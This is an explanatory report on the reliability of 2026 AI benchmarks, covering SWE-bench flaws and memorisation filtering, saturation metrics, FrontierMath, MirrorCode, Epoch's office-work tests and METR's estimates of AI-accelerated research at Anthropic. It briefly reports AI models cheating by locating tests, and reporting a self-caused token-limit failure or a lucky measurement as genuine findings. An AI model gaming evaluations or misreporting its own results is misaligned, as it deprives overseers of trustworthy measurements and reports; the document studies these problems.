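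A model can also know the answer from its training data, as GPT-5.2 did with edit_only, or cheat by finding the tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's evaluation. The score alone does not show which of these happened, so Fable 5's 80% does not prove that it had memorised anything. But above about 75%, a higher score on SWE-bench Pro increasingly depends on guessing or remembering what the original developers did, which the benchmark is not supposed to measure.

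If 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are faulty, a model that passed all the others and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it would have to have passed at least 51 of the faulty tasks.

OpenAI could resolve much of this by publishing its verdicts on which tasks are sound and which are broken. Anyone with a model's results could then score it separately on each group. A lead that came mostly from the sound tasks would be real, whatever the overall score. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish this kind of second score, along with audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests and the checks for leaks.

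### Anthropic's memorisation filter

Anthropic published a second score for Mythos Preview after removing tasks that models might have memorised, but it did not screen out broken tasks. It found some signs of memorisation in all three SWE-bench versions it checked. In one case, the model worked out and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the official solution and reproduced that solution's helper functions exactly.

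To estimate how much memorisation affected the scores, Anthropic had a Claude model compare each solution with the official fix and give a probability, from 0 to 1, that the tested model had memorised the fix. The auditing model looked for signs such as identical code where other approaches were possible, and ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program searched for copied comments. If either check flagged any attempt by any tested model, Anthropic removed the problem for all of them. It then recalculated the scores at every possible cut-off for the memorisation probability.

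The filter keeps every problem at a cut-off of 1. At 0.7, Anthropic's reference setting, it removed 8% to 15% of the problems in each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by no more than 3.5 percentage points.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Full lead (points) | Smallest possible lead at 0.7 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.8% | 93.9% | 13.1 | 9.6 |
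| SWE-bench Pro | 53.4% | 77.8% | 24.4 | 20.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 87.3% | 9.5 | 6.0 |

Anthropic reported a substantial lead at stricter settings too, until fewer than about 30 problems were left and the results became too noisy to use. It concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement.

A lead that remains after filtering is weaker evidence than it seems, because an imperfect filter can leave a clear lead even if memorisation produced all of it. *anthropic-error*, by the pseudonymous programmer kmdupr33, contains a short simulation of two imaginary models. One solves 80% of the problems. The other solves the same ones plus about half of the rest, and each extra success has a higher probability of memorisation. Applying a cut-off of 0.7 reduces the second model's lead from ten points to about four and a half.

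On SWE-bench Pro, Mythos Preview kept at least 86% of its lead after filtering. The simulated lead shrank much more, so memorisation is unlikely to be the main explanation there. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the filter could have removed more than a third of the lead. Anthropic noticed that its older models did worse on the flagged problems while Mythos Preview did not, and accepted that Mythos Preview might have memorised some of the harder ones.

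The filter also checks for copied code, so it could miss a model that has memorized only a fact, such as the name of the new parameter, edit_only. If the model wrote its own code around that name, the result might not resemble the official fix closely enough to be flagged, even though having the name can be enough to pass a faulty test.

Anthropic also argued that Mythos Preview had improved by similar amounts on internal benchmarks that are in no training data. Outsiders cannot check this. The blog analysis *How good is Mythos?* put the model about three months ahead of the trend on SWE-bench Pro, but only a month or two ahead on many other high-quality benchmarks, and mentioned memorisation as a possible concern. OpenAI would soon withdraw its support for SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark on which Mythos Preview looked strongest.

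### CharXiv and MMMU-Pro

CharXiv Reasoning is a visual reasoning benchmark that asks questions about charts from scientific papers. Anthropic found most of the benchmark's questions and answers in the training data. It rewrote 100 of the questions to change the answers but keep the difficulty about the same, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. A model that had only memorised the old answers would do worse on the new questions.

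Mythos Preview and two rival models all scored slightly higher on the rewritten questions than on the originals. *Section 6*, a set of online notes on the card, gives Mythos Preview's scores as 83.2% on the originals and 85.1% on the rewritten questions. Anthropic reasonably concluded that memorised answers had little effect, and reported the benchmark. But with 100 questions, chance can move a score by about seven points either way, so the check could have missed a small effect.

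Anthropic left out MMMU-Pro, which uses images from sources such as textbooks and university exams, and gave its reasons. It had found many of the images in its training data and could not easily write equivalent questions for most of them. The few charts it could have rewritten would not have represented the rest of the test. Anthropic therefore could not estimate the effect of the leak, which it had been able to do where it published a score.

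### How quickly benchmarks wear out

Even a benchmark with no faults or leaks can saturate. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studies how often this happens. It calls a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest level that seems achievable. If they are indistinguishable but far from that limit, the benchmark has only stagnated, and better models may spread the scores out again.

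Their index compares the gap between the best model's score, s₁, and the fifth-best model's, s₅, with the uncertainty in that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty and close to 0 when it is large. Of the 60 text benchmarks in the study, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high saturation.

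That result depends heavily on how the study calculates uncertainty. It uses the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that a few huge benchmarks do not dominate the results. Suppose the best model scores 94% and the fifth-best 90% on a test with 500 questions. The study's method gives a standard error of about 8 points and an index of 0.78, which means high saturation. The usual formula gives a standard error of 1.7 points and an index of 0.004, which means very low saturation. When the study used the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of its five saturation categories, although their order changed little. The study is therefore better evidence for how benchmarks rank by saturation than for how many are saturated.

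The index also cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation, because Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as the limit. The leading models are therefore always close to the limit, even if they all score 40%.

In a study of 60 benchmarks, older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private. Even if secrecy halved the chance of saturation from 50% to 25%, two or more of the four would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, so the study could easily have missed a large benefit. A private test can still become too easy as models improve, but it is much less likely to end up in their training data, which was one of the two problems with SWE-bench Verified.

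Expert-made benchmarks held up better than crowdsourced ones. This is plausible, but the crowdsourced benchmarks were also older on average, which Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge may explain part of the difference. One of their examples of a lasting expert-made test is ARC-AGI, but its first version no longer distinguishes between the best models. The sample also favours widely used benchmarks and depends on public leaderboards that are often incomplete or out of date.

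### Can a flawed benchmark still rank models?

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, has a more favourable view of benchmarks. He argues that they mainly produce a ranking of models, which can be right even when the scores are not. His best-known example is ImageNet, a test of image recognition. When researchers built a new version of its test set, every model scored lower, but the order of the models hardly changed.

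Some of the coding evidence supports him. When Ding removed the tests with hidden requirements from SWE-Milestone, the ranking held up, even though those tests had favoured models that reproduced the names the original developers had chosen. Mythos Preview also stayed ahead of the older Claude models however strictly Anthropic filtered out memorised problems.

The argument holds only if the faults affect all models about equally. A broken test may affect them equally, but a leak may not, because companies train on different data. Hardt recognises this problem with language models, and his group has proposed giving every model the same training on a task before comparing them. That is difficult when a company does not let outsiders train its model.

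Rankings are also least reliable among the best models, where the gaps are smallest. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that the set-up of the test computers alone could change coding scores by more than the few points that often separate the leaders. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tested six models on the old and new versions of its own benchmark, for which open-source maintainers wrote the grading criteria. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports scores from 47.0% to 54.6% on the old version and from 23.9% to 45.5% on the harder new one. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra came first and second on both, but SWE-2 fell from third to last.

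## Epoch AI's turn to unsolved problems and real office work

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, became too easy even though its questions were private. During 2026, Epoch turned to harder tasks: solving open mathematics problems, rebuilding whole programs, and doing the everyday work of its own staff.

### FrontierMath runs out of questions

FrontierMath has four tiers of original problems. According to systems-analysis.ru, they range from advanced undergraduate and competition mathematics to current research, and most have a definite final answer. Graders therefore only have to compare the model's answer with the known one, but a model can give the right answer without a valid proof.

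Claude Fable 5 scored 87% to 88% in June 2026, and the best model had reached 94% by September. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) admitted that he had predicted 32% by the end of the year, even though he had been more optimistic about AI than most forecasters. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest tier, and called the test saturated.

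Epoch AI had expected this. When it launched a pilot set of unsolved problems early in the year, it wrote on its *FrontierMath* page that models were already solving problems meant only for top experts and would probably soon solve some that no human had. A few such results had already appeared, but it was unclear whether the problems mattered or how hard anyone had tried to solve them. Epoch wanted a list that mathematicians had vetted in advance.

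### Grading a problem with no known answer

FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of questions whose solution is a concrete object that is hard to find but easy to check. One asked for a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. In symbols:

H Hᵀ = 668 I

Here H is the grid, Hᵀ is the same grid with its rows and columns swapped, and I is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. There are 2^446,224 ways to fill the grid, too many to try. But a computer can check a finished grid almost instantly, because it only has to compare 222,778 pairs of rows.

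Epoch writes a checking program, or verifier, for each problem. It runs leading models four times per problem, with web search and a limit of a million output tokens per run. If the verifier accepts an answer, Epoch notes this on the problem's page, but a mathematician must confirm the solution before it counts in the headline chart, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026).

In July Epoch removed two problems because their verifiers would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough. It also dropped a problem that asked for a counterexample, because it was no longer confident that there was one small enough to check.

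Epoch has described solutions to at least four of its problems, and has since removed two of those four from the set. The first problem that AI solved was a conjecture by the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson about hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points). Brian had expected a solution to be publishable in a specialist journal, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Epoch later decided that the problem was not notable enough to keep. Epoch may be right, but if it tends to remove problems after AI solves them, the set will understate progress.

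Mathematicians also disagree about which problems matter. Thomas Bloom, a member of the editorial board, told Epoch AI that every mathematician would probably wonder why some of the problems were included.

Deciding who solved a problem is just as awkward. In August a team using AI solved a problem about M23, a group of symmetries, by finding a polynomial whose roots have exactly those symmetries. One author said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions, so Epoch AI credited the humans. A day later it provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix, which three people and Claude had produced. In September Epoch added a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI, and advised anyone who needed to class every solution as either human or AI to count these as AI. The number of AI solutions can therefore rise because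 Epoch changed its rules, even if no more problems have been solved.

Epoch expanded the set to 50 problems in July, so five solutions would be a score of 10%. That score would differ from 10% on an exam, where somebody can answer every question, because some of the remaining problems may have no solution that a model could find or a verifier could check. The Hadamard problem also can't be used to test the next model once the matrix is public, since the model can look it up. A better model could therefore solve fewer problems than its predecessors, as with searches for unknown software flaws.

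### Two ways to get a usable percentage

The paper *FrontierMath Erdős* points out that most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, which a verifier that checks objects cannot grade. In September, Epoch released a benchmark of the same name to fill this gap. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 of the many questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind, all open as of August. Epoch has written each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A model has to prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget.

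Every model gets the same statements and the same budget, so percentage scores are more meaningful here than in Open Problems. Fixing the statements in advance also prevents a model from proving something slightly easier than the original question. But once a proof is published, that question is no longer a fair test of later models.

Another solution is to use fresh problems whose answers a few people already know. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human help, and thirty experts graded the anonymised proofs. GPT-6 Astra answered seven correctly for $36. ProofCouncil, a harness built on Astra, answered nine for $1,888, about 52 times the cost. The experts could also judge qualities that a proof checker does not assess, such as citation, and found that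 only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. But ten problems are too few to distinguish a model that scores seven from one that scores nine, and the organisers need new problems for every round.

### Rebuilding whole programs

MirrorCode, which Epoch developed with METR, tests models on long coding projects. The model has to recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on a set of tests, some of which the model never sees. The 25 programs include file utilities, data tools, interpreters and cryptography software.

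MirrorCode's tests check only what the finished program does, so a model can organise the code in any way. This avoids the unstated naming requirements that ruined many SWE-bench tasks.

The best-known result is for gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. Assuming a 40-hour work week, the model was between 6 and 49 times as fast. The range is wide because the estimate of the human time is rough.

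All the programs are open source, so models have probably seen the originals in training. Epoch checked for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they did seem to have memorised. Memorisation could still have raised the scores.

Long tasks also make the benchmark slow and expensive. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, one run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, while coding benchmarks often allow $1 to $10 per task. The leaderboard version has 30 tasks (15 programs, each in two programming languages), and Epoch AI runs each one three times. An evaluator who had started the 19-day task when Fable 5 launched would have lost access to the model after three days.

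MirrorCode shows that models can finish large projects when the goal is exact. Programmers' goals are usually less exact, because they are rarely asked to recreate something that already exists.

### Could a model do Epoch's own work?

Epoch's staff have to decide what is worth studying, design experiments and explain the results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes a November test of those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

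The project began in February, when Anson Ho, a senior researcher, tried to get AI to do some of the tasks in his job. It failed all of them. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that looked fine at first, but even after two rounds of feedback, Ho would rather have started again than fix it. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, he gave AI a 5% chance of managing this task by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by around the end of 2028.

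Epoch then built a larger test and ran it on six models in October, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. There were 11 tasks in five areas:

- designing graphics;
- writing short research reports;
- building interactive data tools;
- researching AI data centres;
- designing research projects.

Each model got roughly the information a new employee would have, plus its own workspace and Google account. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in the 23 October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that each model had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch judged the work against a rubric listing what it would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

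Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) concludes that work of this quality from a person would have been rejected or sent back for revision.

The models were fairly good at coding and data analysis, but worse at using judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

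Fable 5.1 made a different kind of mistake when Epoch showed it many of the organisation's graphics and asked for a new one in the same style. It put so much information into the chart that readers would have struggled to see the point. An Epoch designer given the same request produced a clean, simple chart.

A score of 65% does not mean that models are 65% of the way to doing the job. The items they met may have been the easy ones, and one serious mistake can make the rest of the work useless. Suppose a task has ten rubric items and a model meets each one independently 65% of the time. Its chance of meeting all ten is:

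0.65^10 ≈ 0.013, or 1.3%

A model would have to meet each item about 93% of the time to complete the whole task half the time. This calculation assumes the items are independent, which real items are not, but it shows how a model could improve a lot and still fail nearly every task.

### Whether to blame the models, the index or the grading

Some of the failures are clearly the models' own, such as mistaking a fault in their own experimental set-up for a discovery. Anthropic's staff had seen Mythos Preview make a similar mistake in April, when it recorded a lucky measurement as a new best result. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work and had early access to Fable 5.2, was far more impressed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) called the model almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. But he also found important areas where it fell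 well behind people, and he thought these gaps were harder to describe than the simple errors of older models.

The index may also be accurate. Its scale compares models with one another, and no point on it marks the level of a competent employee, so a model can lead with a score of 174 and still be unable to do the job. In the October round, the ranking by office work roughly matched the index. The leading closed models did best, and models with downloadable weights struggled even with well-defined tasks.

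The verdict was so harsh because Epoch's standard is close to all or nothing and the models had to work alone, whereas employees can ask questions and revise a draft. A new employee's first attempt might also miss some items on the rubric. The fairest comparison would have graders score first drafts by staff alongside the models' work without knowing who wrote each one. Epoch's staff also have a personal interest in whether AI can do their jobs, although it's hard to say which way that would bias them.

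The sample is also small. If a model's scores on the 11 tasks typically differed from its average by 20 points, the average would have a standard error of about six points (20/√11), too large to separate two models that were five points apart. The tasks come from one organisation, so they may not represent office work elsewhere.

Epoch also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Including the task would have raised the average from 65% to about 68%, assuming the model scored 100% on it and all tasks counted equally. The effect is small so far, but if Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, "no model meets the standard" will stay true of the remaining tasks even as AI takes over more of the work. Epoch could avoid this by reporting how many of the original tasks it has automated.

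Stricter grading cannot explain the token-limit mistake, so the main cause is probably a real weakness in judgement. The index can easily miss this weakness because most benchmarks reward answers that a computer can check. The same weakness matters for automating AI research, so METR's open-ended tasks, part of the assessment by Kinniment and colleagues, are a useful comparison.

### Theorems as evidence of ability

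While models were failing at Epoch's office work, AI was solving some of the hardest problems in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models on 20 November. An OpenAI system had already proved a result on the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematics behind particle physics. According to *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026), the written proof runs to 1,147 pages, and physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by the third day of its run.

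These results avoid most of the problems that spoil benchmarks. The models could not have memorised proofs that did not yet exist, and nobody can dismiss the questions as too easy. Epoch AI calls such results an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. Each one sets a very high lower bound on ability.

A single theorem does not show how often a model succeeds. If a model had a 1% chance of solving each of 300 famous problems, it would solve at least one of them with a probability of 95%:

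1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

The newspapers would report the one success, and few readers would hear about the other 299 attempts.

OpenAI's mathematics release of 6 October is more informative because the number of attempts is known. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI presented results from an internal model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted results for 372 of the approximately 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27%. It therefore fully solved about 6% of all the problems it was given. That rate is extraordinary for problems that mathematicians had left open, but readers could not have calculated it from the 234 successes alone.

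The release also shows how much Open Problems leaves out. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, which are concrete objects that a verifier can often check. Most of the others were general proofs. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing, so the model did not need the enormous teams of AI agents behind some earlier discoveries.

A theorem is weaker evidence about the models that customers can buy. The Riemann proof came from internal models and a professional mathematician, and the finished proof does not show how much each contributed. It also does not show that the same models could run a research project. A mathematician can give a model a precise statement and a proof checker that rejects every mistake, but GPT-6 Astra had no such checker to detect that its token limit was too low.

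## METR's autumn 2026 assessments of research ability

In June 2026, METR found that it could no longer use its hardest tasks to set an upper limit on a Claude model's research ability. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its most difficult software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. Mythos 5 still misread subtle instructions at times, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But METR based this judgment partly on information from Anthropic, and said it would need more time, more tests and more information from the company to be more confident.

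In autumn 2026, METR built longer, messier tasks. It also began to study actual research, using Anthropic's internal records to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's progress.

### Tasks that take a person a week

METR published results from its larger suite on 20 November, in the report by Kinniment and colleagues. The suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in Time Horizon 1.1. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the main results: models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task that the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Over a year, that means:

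growth in a year = 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

On the January suite, with a doubling time of 131 days, time horizons grew about sevenfold a year.

The new figures are consistent with the old estimate for Mythos Preview. If a 16-hour horizon in early April doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 41 hours by early September, when OpenAI released GPT-6. This is a weak check because the old estimate was very uncertain and the models and tasks differ.

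Timing people on tasks this long is very expensive. Three successful attempts at a 40-hour task take about 120 hours of expert work. At that rate, 100 such tasks would take 12,000 hours, or about six years for one full-time employee, even if nobody failed. When METR lacked these timings in its earlier suite, it used expert estimates or times from its quality checks.

ErnestScribbler measured how much errors in the human times could matter in that earlier suite. Allowing for separate uncertainty about each task made the confidence intervals only 14% wider, because errors across many tasks partly cancel out. An error in the same direction on every task would matter more. If it were as large as the typical difference between one person and another, it would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 or 92 hours.

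An error of that kind leaves the doubling time alone, but one that grows with task length does not. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people. Suppose that the people timed on 40-hour tasks work twice as fast as those timed on one-hour tasks. By the standard of the people who did the short tasks, the 40-hour tasks are then really 80-hour tasks. A rise in the horizon from 1 hour to 40 is 5.3 doublings, while a rise from 1 hour to 80 is 6.3. If models took the same number of months to make the rise, the true doubling time would be:

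3.6 × 5.3 / 6.3 ≈ 3.0 months

The published trend would then be too slow. It would be too fast if METR's experts overestimate the length of the longest tasks, as Barry thought likely for the earlier suite.

Item response theory partly solves this problem because it doesn't need human completion times. However, it works poorly for the hardest tasks. If every model fails a task, the results can't distinguish a 50-hour task from a 500-hour one. Kinniment and colleagues report their own modelled measure, MCI, as well as time horizons, and include robustness checks and diagnostics for the horizons. In October, Nguyen and Fithian had recommended that readers always look at a horizon together with diagnostic plots, particularly when a test grows to include longer tasks.

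### The gap between test tasks and employees' work

Two days before METR's report, OpenAI published figures on how its models did on tasks its employees had given them. According to Newsroom America, which summarises coverage by *MIT Technology Review*, the models did worse on these than on the tasks in METR's original suite, which were easier to do and simpler to check.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to quantify the difference. He converted scores on Epoch's capability index into predicted METR horizons at an 80% success rate, then compared those with figures OpenAI and Google had published about work inside the companies. The predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

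These ratios compare real work with a prediction, not with METR's own measurements. The conversion from an index score to a time horizon is shaky, and a similar conversion gave a result above METR's whole interval for Mythos Preview. Still, a gap this large would not be surprising, since METR had found similarly large gaps between software tasks and tasks that involve using a computer through its screen.

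If the gap stays the same size, performance on real work would be about a year and a half behind the tests and improving just as fast, since a ratio of 33 is about five doublings at 3.6 months each. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated trend. Kwa defends the time horizon on the grounds that its growth rate is accurate even if the absolute lengths are not, and a widening gap would undermine that defence.

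Four months is a short time in which to judge a trend, and the internal tasks may have changed over that time. Employees who come to trust a model may start giving it messier work of the same length. The success rate would then rise slowly even if the model was improving quickly. OpenAI would have to rerun a fixed sample of its June tasks on the October models to separate changes in the models from changes in the tasks.

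### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

METR's new suite also has tasks that no program can grade. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The evaluation-design task is especially relevant to whether testing can keep up, because METR is short of hard, well-made tests and a model that could design them would relieve the shortage. METR's existing tests are becoming too easy for some models, but those models cannot yet write good replacements.

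METR's staff are well placed to grade this work because they would use it themselves. But expert grading is slow, and standards can drift as graders get used to better work from AI. A count of useful designs also stays at zero until a model's first success, however much the designs improve before then. Even if METR had graded 30 designs and found none useful, the true success rate could be as high as 10%. At that rate, a researcher might gain little from the model, since finding one good design would mean reading about nine bad ones.

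A graded scale shows more progress. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. But Faisal's article states that no model cleared the bar on work that needs judgement. The two accounts are compatible only if METR could consider a design borderline acceptable and still not use it.

The task of scoring arguments resembles Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a set of conceptual arguments with ratings that METR has used in its tests of unreleased models. An argument about philosophy has no answer key, so such a test has to compare the model's ratings with human ones. This works while models are worse judges than people, but it would be a poor way to recognise a model with better judgement than the raters, because every disagreement counts against the model, even when the model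 is right.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations. He was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and thought that understanding this more fully would take much more work. METR's Matt Putz, who contributed to the report, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. This is a serious limitation because progress on work that a program can grade may not carry over to choosing a research direction.

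### The pre-release evaluation of Mythos 5.2

METR also tests some models before their release. It had ten business days with each of two Claude models that came out in September, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, which is too little time for a full set of new tests. In the first of these evaluations, METR (2026) therefore drew mainly on information from Anthropic:

- the model's scores on 212 benchmarks;
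- written answers to a questionnaire about its abilities and the factors that affect how well people can control it;
- an interview with a member of the Anthropic team that tracks AI's effect on research.

METR added a few tests of its own, including Sunlight, in which the model carries out open-ended research and writes a report. Another, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, is a restricted version of a popular public competition to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible.

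The Speedrun's score has no obvious maximum. Like Anthropic's uncapped research tasks, it can therefore still rank very capable models but cannot rule out a dangerous ability. The competition is also public, so models may have learned from other people's solutions.

In *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2*, METR (2026) concluded that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks that can be checked. It based this mainly on the model's strong Speedrun result and on Anthropic's answers in the questionnaire and interview. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research, but thought it unlikely.

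The two conclusions fit the pattern in METR's other results. A model can become much better at making a program run faster without becoming much better at deciding which program to write. But the evidence for the second conclusion is weaker than for the first, because a strong Speedrun result does not rule out strong abilities in other areas.

METR made these observations of an early snapshot on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before Anthropic released the model. If Anthropic improved the model after that, METR's conclusions could understate the released version's ability. METR referred readers to a later assessment for a broader view because that assessment drew on much more internal information.

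The September evaluation of Opus 5.5 explains why testing a model is not enough to answer the question. METR (2026) set out to assess two claims: that using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically speed up research at Anthropic, and that AI had already dramatically sped up research there while the company was developing the model. Testers can learn something about the first claim from the model's performance, but to assess the second they need to know what happened inside the company.

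### Estimating how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

METR got that kind of access for its next project. Anthropic showed it internal metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for training in each domain, benchmark scores for unreleased models, the company's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed staff. It published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

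Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's central findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times). AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

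The estimate is a large change from earlier in the year. In June, Anthropic argued that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. In September, the system card for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz. He adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that the team's expectations biased its findings.

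The main public measurement is Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. It has risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, compared with about 15 before, or 1.9 times as fast. An earlier estimate of about 1.7 times rose when METR included more of Anthropic's unreleased models.

Including Anthropic's internal models makes sense because they are the best evidence of what the company can build, but it can also distort the comparison. At the old pace of about 15 points a year, ratios of 1.7 and 1.9 correspond to about 26 and 29 points a year. If the line covers one year, an internal model that raises its endpoint by three points would account for the whole difference. Anthropic also had unreleased models before October 2025, so a fair comparison needs internal models from both periods.

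In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that the data also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced the larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. On this reading, AI still sped up progress, but by less than METR's headline figure. dprkay accepted METR's finding that the jump alone could not explain the data.

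The two descriptions are hard to tell apart. METR's line predicts a rise of about 29 points over the next year, and dprkay's predicts about 25. The index can easily be off by a few points for a single model near the top of the scale, so it may take several more releases to distinguish them.

**What the interval means.** On a multiplicative scale, the middle of METR's interval is almost exactly two:

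√(1.3 × 3) ≈ 1.97

If the uncertainty is symmetrical on that scale, the true acceleration is about as likely to be below two as above it. Anthropic's own threshold for dramatic acceleration is a doubling that is plausibly due to AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report. Anthropic had written in a securities filing the same week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The estimate is too close to the threshold for readers to tell from the published numbers whether Cotra or Anthropic is right.

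**How much faster the researchers must be.** Cotra also worked out what a doubling implies about the people doing the research. Progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. Let c be the yearly growth from computing power and s the yearly growth from algorithms, so that the total is c + s. If the total doubles while c stays the same, algorithms have to supply 2(c + s) − c, which is 2s + c. Their growth has therefore risen by a factor of:

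r = (2s + c) / s = 2 + c/s

If computing power had been contributing half as much as algorithms, r is 2.5, and if it had been contributing equally, r is 3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Cotra also assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Raising progress by a factor of r without more experiments then requires raising labour by a factor of r², or 4 to 9. She suggests that this labour factor may be about 10 today, because the easier ideas run out sooner when progress is faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from internal models.

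The agreement is interesting but not very strong. Cotra describes her figure as very uncertain, and small changes to the assumptions move it a lot. Kaplan has since written that better algorithms were the main source of recent gains. If so, c/s would be small, r would be close to 2, and the gain in labour needed at the start would be about fourfold. The staff's figure is doubtful too. METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing, and the difficulty people have in answering such questions accurately.

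In April, Anthropic had assumed that doubling the speed of progress would take a gain of about 40-fold. Under that assumption, a 12-fold gain would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.6. If a tenfold gain is enough to double it, as Cotra suggests, the factor would be 2.1. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how badly a shortage of computing power holds researchers back. METR analysed possible bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

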